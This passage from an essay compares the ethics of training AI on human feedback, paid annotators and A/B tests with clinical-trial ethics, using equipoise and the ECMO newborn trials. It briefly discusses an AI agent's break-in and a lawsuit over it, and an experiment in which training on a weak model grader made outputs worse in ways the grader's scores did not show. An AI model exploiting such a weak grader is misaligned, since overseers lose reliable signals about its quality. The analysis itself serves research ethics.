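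California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The state still has to prove its case, but the suit shows that a developer can face legal costs for what a model does before release.

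Liability gives developers a reason to prevent such harm, but it applies only after the harm is done, and only if somebody discovers what happened. A large platform has security staff who may notice an intrusion, but the owner of a small website that an agent has damaged may never learn who was responsible.

### What the developer pays

Developers' first cost is annotation. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment* reports that one effort to align GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, used 40 labelers and more than 100,000 labeled examples. That is an average of more than 2,500 examples per labeler, or about 83 hours of work each if an example takes two minutes. According to the paper, such costs are likely to grow, particularly in fields like health and science, where developers need experts.

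Testing with good support costs more per result. Kim and colleagues paid their 20 testers a total of $760 for 82 attempts to elicit harmful responses, of which 52 succeeded. That is about $9 per attempt or $15 per success, not including the cost of the researchers who screened and watched over the testers.

Developers could use some of the money saved by efficient learning to treat annotators better. At $1 per comparison, the tenfold reduction in comparisons that Asghari and colleagues achieved would cut a bill of $200,000 to $20,000. Spending 50% more on each comparison, for higher pay and counseling, would raise the bill to $30,000, and the developer would still save $170,000.

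Shorter shifts also protect annotators, but they can delay the model. If a new model is better by 0.01 per use on the scale of earlier examples, and people would use it a million times a day, users lose 70,000 over a week's delay. The developer can avoid the delay by hiring more annotators, in which case more people see the material but each sees less of it. Kirk and colleagues point out that waiting can also cost money, since a developer with its own annotation team may have to pay people while the model retrains between batches.

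Containment means keeping an agent away from systems it could damage. The developer pays for isolated computers and for people to monitor them, and may learn less from the tests. For example, an agent without internet access can't harm outside websites, but the developer can't find out how it would behave online.

Even an expensive test is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose one in 100,000 of a model's responses is dangerous, and annotators read 40,000 responses before release. The chance that any of them sees a dangerous one is about 33%. If the released model gives 10 million responses a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous, and users will suffer the consequences until someone finds the fault, as Cursor's users did.

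### Feedback from other models

A developer can reduce annotators' exposure by having another model judge the responses. Ye and Benton (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. For each task, they took the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores as the maximum.

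When each model instead graded its own kind of work without the expert's help, training achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. Further training made the work worse in the expert's judgment. The developer would notice this decline only by asking an expert, because it doesn't show up in the weaker grader's scores. If nobody checked, later users would get the worse model.

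Ye and Benton got much better results when they regularly retrained the grader on fresh assessments from the expert. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the maximum improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, and all of it with three times fewer. For experiment plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Synthetic feedback can therefore replace most, but not all, expert judgments in these tasks.

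The remaining judgments take more work, because the grader learned much more reliably from the expert's full written assessments than from scores alone. If a person takes ten minutes to write an assessment and one minute to give a score, reducing the number of judgments tenfold saves no time. Ye and Benton counted judgments rather than hours, and no people did the judging.

When Ye and Benton improved the grader by changing its instructions, examples chosen for uncertainty or disagreement helped no more than random ones. If this also holds for sensitive subjects, developers could spare annotators the most disturbing examples without making the grader less accurate. But the experiments used stories and research plans, which are rarely traumatic, so someone would have to test this on content that is.

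The judgment of a stronger model used as the expert may also be wrong. In these tests, a full improvement means matching the results of training on that model's scores. If the stronger model misses a subtle insult, the model being trained may learn that the insult is acceptable. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. Replacing such testers with a model would spare them distress before release, but people from the same group could then encounter insults the model missed when they use the product.

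Suppose a developer uses a model grader so that annotators don't have to read 5,000 disturbing responses, but the grader misses a fault that affects one response in 10,000. A million later uses would produce about 100 harmful responses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the responses are and whether the annotators had support. Someone in a crisis who receives one of the 100 may be harmed much more than an annotator who reads it with a counselor nearby.

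Labelers lose their pay when a developer replaces them with a model. A Kenyan labeler with few other jobs available would probably be better off with safer work at a decent wage than with no work, even if a model is cheaper for the developer.

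## What the ethics of clinical trials permits

In a clinical trial, some patients get a treatment that turns out to be worse, and doctors use what they learn to treat later patients better. Medical ethicists have argued for decades about when doctors may run such trials. A developer whose model learns from people faces much the same question, though usually with less at stake for each person.

### Individual and collective ethics

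Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, takes two ethical standards from the researchers Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz. A trial follows collective ethics if its design gives the whole group the greatest total benefit, and individual ethics if it gives each patient the greatest benefit at the time of treatment. Suppose the evidence so far makes treatment A 60% likely to be better than treatment B. Under individual ethics, the next patient gets A, but under collective ethics they may get B if the result would help enough later patients.

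Some writers use "individual ethics" more loosely, to mean the interests of everyone in the trial as opposed to those of future patients. Sim points out that this only compares a small group with a large one. Keeping cumulative regret low has the same limitation, because it protects the people served during learning only as a group. A limit on what each person can lose comes closer to individual ethics. Counting only the final model leaves out the people involved in learning, who belong to the group too, so it fits neither standard unless they have nothing to lose.

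### Theoretical and clinical equipoise

Taken strictly, individual ethics would forbid doctors from assigning treatments at random once one looked better. In 1974, the legal scholar Charles Fried proposed that random assignment is acceptable while the investigator is uncertain which treatment is better, a state he called equipoise, because the investigator then doesn't knowingly give any patient the worse one.

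Freedman (1987) argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that Fried's version is too fragile to be useful. If equipoise means that the evidence is exactly balanced, which Freedman calls theoretical equipoise, the first few results will upset it, and the hunch that led to the trial may already have done so. Doctors tend to feel uneasy near the end of a trial, when a result is just short of statistical significance. But the last pair of patients adds no more to the result than the first pair did, so a doctor who worries about enrolling the last pair should also worry about enrolling the first. Having an independent committee monitor the results and keep them from the doctors doesn't solve the problem. Freedman compares this to a doctor failing to call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

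Freedman's alternative is clinical equipoise, an honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. A trial must start while that disagreement exists, and its design must make it reasonable to expect that a successful trial would settle it. The doctor running it may strongly prefer one treatment, as long as they recognize that competent colleagues prefer the other. Equipoise ends once no open-minded clinician who knew the evidence would still choose the losing treatment.

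The first condition rules out trials of treatments that no expert supports, such as the discredited cancer remedy Laetrile, even if patients demand them. The second rules out trials so artificial that their results couldn't change what doctors do. By the same reasoning, it rules out trials too small to convince anybody, because their patients bear the risks for nothing.

### Consent and the therapeutic misconception

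Freedman gives no moral weight to a doctor's preference for a treatment if the evidence for it wouldn't convince other doctors. A patient may still give it weight on learning that the doctor would choose that treatment for their own family. Freedman therefore says that doctors with a decided preference, based on more than a hunch, may have to disclose both the preference and that other experts disagree. Patients who trust their own doctor's judgment more than the profession's can refuse to take part.

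Consent can't replace equipoise, however. Some writers had suggested that patients could agree to forgo the best treatment for the sake of research. Freedman replies that a competent doctor shouldn't offer a treatment they judge inferior, even to someone who would accept it, and doubts that enough very ill patients would be so generous. This view is stricter than the argument from paid consent.

Many patients also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. They believe the trial will choose their treatment to suit their needs, a mistake called the therapeutic misconception, and they often still believe it after a detailed explanation of random assignment. Chatbot users could easily make a similar mistake. Someone who sees two responses side by side may assume they are the system's two best attempts, when the system may have picked one for what it could learn.

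### Three trials of a treatment for newborns

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so damaged lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan and elsewhere had used it to save newborns who seemed certain to die. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues explain that they felt compelled to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies. They enrolled only babies who they believed had at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment.

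The investigators chose response-adaptive randomization, which shifts the odds of assignment toward the treatment that is doing better. The procedure worked like an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. A random draw decided each baby's treatment, and the ball went back. Each survival then added a ball for the treatment the baby had received, and each death added a ball for the other treatment.

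The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. Three of the four balls now stood for ECMO, and every later draw came up ECMO. After ten babies the doctors stopped drawing and gave ECMO to two more. All 11 babies on ECMO survived, one of them with severe brain damage from a hemorrhage. The doctors asked for consent only from parents whose baby was about to get ECMO, on the grounds that only the new treatment required it, so under that design nobody asked the parents of the baby who died.

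Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Other doctors objected that the study had only one control, who was also its sickest baby. Ignoring the shifting odds, if the treatments had been equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die anyway, that baby would have been the control about one time in 12.

The design made a lopsided result likely. If every baby lived on ECMO and died without it, which is close to what the doctors expected, ten draws from this urn would assign two babies to the control group on average, with a 36% chance of one or none. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have raised the average to 3.1 controls, or about one more death under the same assumption.

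*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a second trial, at two Harvard hospitals. Ware and colleagues knew that 11 of 13 similar babies treated there in 1982 and 1983 had died, but also that another center had reported that all 15 babies given a modified conventional treatment had survived, and that some doctors feared ECMO would cause brain hemorrhages. They divided babies equally between ECMO and conventional treatment until four had died on one treatment, then gave the other to every later baby.

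| Trial | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Harvard, while randomizing | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Harvard, afterwards | 19 of 20 | – |
| United Kingdom | 63 of 93 | 38 of 92 |

Ware concluded that ECMO increases survival. During the randomized phase, all four babies who died had received conventional treatment, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the treatments were equally good. Yet 60% of the babies on conventional treatment survived, compared with 15% in the hospitals' records, so the skeptics had been right not to rely on those records. Some colleagues thought randomization should have continued after the fourth death, because the last 20 babies had no controls. *The Parachute Problem* recounts the opposite objection from the doctor Robert Truog, who considered it indefensible to deny babies in a control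 group a treatment that might save them.

British doctors were still unsure about ECMO, partly because they feared that more survivors would mean more children with severe disabilities. The country's five ECMO centers agreed to offer it to newborns only within a trial. Between 1993 and 1995, they enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals and assigned about half to ECMO and the rest to conventional treatment. The organizers stopped the trial early on the advice of independent monitors. By then, 54 of the 92 babies assigned to conventional treatment had died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO. If the death rate had been the same in both groups as in the ECMO group, about 24 more babies would have lived.

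*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (2008), a review of four trials including these three, reports that the risk of death with ECMO was 44% of the risk without it. In the UK trial, the risk of death or severe disability by age four was also lower with ECMO, at 62% of the risk with conventional treatment.

Doctors still disagree about the first trial's role in ECMO's history. *The Story of ECMO* calls it the critical trial. In *Our study 20 years on*, a retrospective on the UK trial, Macrae and Field (2016) say that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back ECMO's wider use.

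The Michigan design protected the babies in the trial, but it produced so little evidence that the Harvard and UK trials assigned another 102 babies to conventional treatment. Doctors might have wanted some of the later trials' evidence anyway, especially about disability. The Michigan trial was also too small. If doctors had split the same 12 babies evenly and conventional treatment had worked as well as it later did at Harvard, two or three of the six controls would probably have died, which is weak evidence too. Even so, some of the risk that the Michigan doctors avoided fell on babies in later trials, and a regret total that covers only one trial doesn't include them.

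### The debate on shifting the odds

Robertson and colleagues report that critics still treat the Michigan trial as a key reason to avoid response-adaptive randomization, and quote one group of statisticians who advise anyone considering it to "Just Say No". Defenders cite Thompson, who wanted to avoid sacrificing patients to the worse treatment. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* therefore calls it ironic that critics consider response-adaptive trials unethical.

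Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in a 2015 article that shifting the odds makes trials of two treatments less efficient, so they need more patients. They also objected that sicker patients can't wait to enroll until the odds have improved. And they expect the therapeutic misconception to be worst among patients who get the treatment that is doing badly, because their assignment is furthest from what they thought the trial would do for them.

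Sim adds that a larger trial may give the worse treatment to more people, even if it gives it to a smaller share of them. This is possible, but uneven groups alone don't cause it. If a trial with equal groups needs 200 patients, 100 get the worse treatment. A trial that always assigns 70% of patients to the better treatment needs about 238 for the same precision, if outcomes vary equally on both treatments, and only 71 get the worse one. An adaptive trial gives the worse treatment to more people than the equal trial only if it loses precision in other ways, for example because the odds of assignment favor the worse treatment early on. If it needed 360 patients and 30% got the worse treatment, that would be 108 people, compared with 100 in the equal trial.

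Sim objects mainly on principle, arguing that shifting the odds doesn't serve individual ethics. Defenders often say it does, because early results already show which treatment is better for the next patient. But a trial that moves the odds to 80:20 still gives one patient in five the treatment that looks worse, and a doctor loyal to each patient would give the better treatment every time. Defenders can reply that most patients benefit, but that reply appeals to the total benefit across patients, which is a matter of collective ethics. Sim also asks why evidence strong enough to justify steering some patients away from a treatment isn't strong enough to justify stopping the trial, or switching the patients already taking that treatment.

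Christopher Palmer, whom Sim quotes, answers that 9:1 odds are still better for a participant than 1:1. This seems right for a patient choosing between two trials, provided the odds favor the treatment that is actually better. Sim's argument refutes the claim that unequal odds satisfy individual ethics, but it doesn't show that a patient should prefer the trial with equal odds.

While experts still disagree about which treatment is better, a higher chance of getting the one that is ahead may not count as a benefit. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, argues that during clinical equipoise nobody has good reason to think patients on one treatment are better off than those on the other, so doctors shouldn't advertise the shifting odds as an advantage to participants. Hey supports adaptive trials where they help the research system as a whole, and thinks dropping a treatment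 once it has clearly failed fits equipoise well.

London (2018), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, replies to critics by comparing the trial to a health system whose doctors disagree, whereas the critics treat it as a single doctor with one opinion. Suppose 50 of 100 experts prefer treatment A, 30 prefer B and 20 prefer C. Patients could meet any of these doctors in ordinary practice, so a trial that assigns treatments in the same proportions treats nobody worse than a competent doctor would. As results favor A, some experts change their minds sooner than others. The groups become perhaps 70, 20 and 10, and the trial adjusts its odds of assigning each treatment to match. The trial has to drop C when no reasonable expert still recommends it, because a treatment that a doctor may not give outright may not be assigned by lottery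 either, even at low odds.

London argues that averaging experts' opinions can give absurd results, in reply to the objection that a trial could act on the average and so become a single decision maker again. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that treatment A works and a 90% chance that it is hot in Beijing, while another gives each a 10% chance. Both experts consider the two unrelated. The average of their opinions gives A a 50% chance of working, but this rises to 82% on news that Beijing is hot. The example counts against simple averaging, though not against every way of combining opinions.

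London's argument shows that shifting the odds can be permissible, but it is less clear that real trials shift them for the right reason. Trials usually set the odds with a formula based on patients' results, without surveying experts, and the formula's odds can differ greatly from expert opinion. After two babies had been treated, the Michigan urn gave the next baby a 75% chance of receiving ECMO, while many doctors remained unconvinced after 12. London does ask trial designers to represent skeptical experts as well as enthusiastic ones.

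*The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials* (2017) also recommends clinical equipoise as the standard. People who plan trials disagree partly along professional lines. Legocki, Meurer and colleagues surveyed 53 of them for *Clinical trialist perspectives on the ethics of adaptive clinical trials* (2015). Clinicians and consultant statisticians mostly thought that adaptive trials probably or definitely had ethical advantages for patients, while academic statisticians' answers ranged from "possibly" to "probably not". Only five academic statisticians took part, and about ten of the 53 respondents worked on the project designing the adaptive trials.

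Kimmelman and London later co-authored *Adaptive versus Fixed Designs in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025), which asks researchers to justify either kind of design case by case, without favoring one because it is traditional or new. It names three values to weigh: evidence that improves care, less avoidable harm to participants, and careful use of scarce money and staff.

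In one of their examples, a trial's designers underestimate how much outcomes vary. If the true variance is one and a half times their guess, a trial planned for 80% power has only about 63%, so its patients may take risks for an inconclusive result. Planning to check the variance during the trial and enroll more patients if necessary would avoid this. But an interim check can leak results to people who then treat or recruit patients differently, and complex designs need statisticians and computing that poorer countries may lack. Baas and colleagues also warn about changes over time. If later patients are healthier for reasons unrelated to the treatment, a treatment that most of them receive will look better than it is.

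### Objections to A/B tests

Companies that test products on their users face an objection to random assignment itself, which has little to do with equipoise. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unproven policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues described possible policies to 5,873 people across 16 studies. In one scenario, a hospital could print safety precautions on doctors' badges or on posters. People often accepted either policy for everyone but objected to assigning the two at random to find out which worked better.

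Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn argued that this needn't show a dislike of experiments. Suppose 30 of 100 people object only to the badges, and another 30 only to the posters. Each policy has 30 opponents, but a test of both has 60, because it includes something that each of them dislikes. In their studies of corporate policies, people considered an experiment no worse than the worst policy in it.

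Heck, Meyer and colleagues (2020) then had 1,955 people judge both the policies and the test, which avoids this problem. Many still approved of both policies but disapproved of the test. But Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis titled their 2023 paper *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. The objection seems real in some cases, and how common it is probably depends on the scenario.

None of this shows that the objectors are right. A company that gives an untested version to everyone exposes more people and learns less than one that tries it on a tenth of them. If neither version is known to be better, the principle of equipoise favors the test. Objectors may have a better case if they don't trust the company to act on the results in their interest.

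### The paid annotator

Annotators resemble the healthy volunteers who are the first people to take many new drugs. These volunteers do it for money and don't need the drug, so no doctor owes them the better treatment, and equipoise gives them little protection. They depend instead on informed consent, limits on risk, and a good reason for running the trial.

Annotators know they are taking part, which users may not. Their consent is informed only if the developer tells them what they will have to read, and the workers who sued Scale AI allege that it didn't. They must also be able to stop. The Korean testers described earlier could leave at any time with full pay, but someone who would lose a month's rent by refusing a task is much less free to stop. Higher pay helps, but it can tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, which is a familiar worry about healthy volunteers in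 clinical trials.

Experts should be uncertain about what an annotator's judgment will be, though they need not be uncertain about which response is better for the annotator. If the developer could predict the judgment, or a model grader could supply it equally well, the annotator would read a disturbing response unnecessarily. The equivalent of Freedman's second condition is that a project should collect enough judgments to improve the model, since otherwise all of them are wasted.

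In a 2006 drug trial in London, six healthy men received a new antibody, TGN1412, one after another on the same morning. All six became critically ill. If the doctors had waited to see how the first man reacted, they could have spared the other five. A developer with a new kind of disturbing material could likewise give it to one well-supported annotator before sending it to 50.

Fair selection means not choosing people for a burden because they are poor or easy to recruit. A developer selects unfairly if it sends its most disturbing material wherever wages are lowest, even if every annotator there agrees to the work. Sending the material elsewhere would take away jobs, so better pay and support may be fairer. Someone who doesn't need the labels should decide when to pause a project. They could set the rule in advance, such as pausing if two of the first 20 annotators still have trouble sleeping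 a week later.

### The user who compares two responses

A user who sees two responses knows that something unusual is happening and can usually ignore the request to choose, which is a weak form of consent. A line saying that one response may be experimental would strengthen that consent with almost no downside. Users can understand "we may be trying something new" without knowing the odds, so this notice would avoid Sim's worry that patients can't follow an explanation of changing odds.

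It is harder to say whether experts are uncertain. Liu and colleagues' system follows a randomly drawn reward model, much as the patient in London's example is sent to a random doctor. But the reward models aren't independent experts. They were trained on the same comparisons, none has passed a test of competence, and they may disagree simply because those comparisons included nothing like the response being judged. Their disagreement shows that there is something to learn, but it doesn't show that a competent person would recommend either response.

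London's rule on lotteries hardly matters when a user asks for a recipe or a birthday poem. When a user asks about medicines, the rule would exclude any response that no competent pharmacist would give, even if Thompson sampling showed it to only one user in 1,000. A developer could have pharmacists approve the kinds of response that the system may compare. This would prevent some avoidable risk, and the system could still learn which acceptable explanation people understand best.

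The remaining risk is that the user believes the worse response. When two responses disagree, the user can see that one may be wrong, but a user with no way to check may pick the one that sounds more confident. The developer can reduce this risk by asking for comparisons mainly where users can judge the result, as with code.

To select people fairly, the developer should spread the requests across its users rather than direct them mostly at those who don't pay or who have no other chatbot in their language. It should also stop asking about a pair of responses once the answer is clear. An outside reviewer could check a sample of the comparisons for harm, because the system's record shows only which response people liked.

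### The user who gets a new version unawares

The doctors in the Michigan trial sought consent for the new treatment, though not for the old one. An A/B test requires even less of the developer. A user may get the new version without knowing there is one, having at most accepted general terms of service. A developer could announce that it tests new versions and let people stay with the old one. Those who agree may differ from those who don't, which would make the results less representative, but this seems acceptable for a model that gives personal advice.

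Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update despite its good test results. By Freedman's standard, this disagreement could justify further testing on a limited number of people, but not giving the update to everybody. The A/B test also failed Freedman's second condition, because it measured users' approval, which couldn't settle a doubt about behavior that users might like.

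Testing on a small share of users limits the avoidable risk, but it also matters which users are chosen. If a company tests a new version every week on a fresh, random 10% of its users, each person spends about five weeks a year on a test version. If it uses the same 10% every time, those users spend all year on test versions and the other 90% never do. Random selection doesn't help the rare users whom a version harms much more than others, like the vulnerable 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, so the company has to look for them separately.

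The Harvard trial's rule of stopping at the fourth death could also work for a chatbot. Suppose the old version seriously harms one user in 10,000. A company gives the new version to 10,000 people and withdraws it at the fourth serious harm. If the new version is no worse, the company will withdraw it by mistake about 2% of the time. If it is five times as dangerous, the company will withdraw it about 73% of the time. This works only if the company finds out about the harms and the person who applies the rule doesn't have a launch date to meet.

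### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Ethics committees review a plan that names the treatments, the doses and the kinds of patients. In autonomous experimentation, an AI system runs the experiments itself. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, points out that these systems could affect services that large populations depend on, such as transportation and healthcare, and that some common safeguards may not work well against their risks.

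Clinical equipoise is a poor fit for AI systems that learn from people. It requires experts to disagree about which of two known treatments is better, and they can't do that for a response the system hasn't written yet. A committee could approve only the rules for how the system explores, such as which topics it must avoid and how far it may depart from its usual responses. Any harm from an unforeseen response would then be partly due to those rules, which makes it harder to say who should have prevented it.

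Companies also don't have a doctor's duty to each patient. That difference matters less if London is right that equipoise doesn't depend on the doctor's role. London bases equipoise on equal regard, the requirement not to show some people less care in order to benefit others. A chatbot company can meet or violate that requirement just as a hospital can.

Most conversations have low stakes, which is a better reason to depart from medical rules. If a chatbot had to ask for formal consent before trying a new way to describe a sofa, people would soon agree to everything without reading it, including tests that could hurt them. It makes more sense to ask for explicit consent only on subjects like health, money and personal crises, and to give a general notice for the rest.

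Clinical trials end, but a model that learns in deployment may never stop learning. Sim argues that patients already in an adaptive trial should hear about new results, because the information they based their consent on goes out of date. A user who consented in January may by June be using a model that has changed hundreds of times and explores subjects the original notice didn't mention. The developer would have to ask for consent again when the kind of risk changes, even if nobody has complained.
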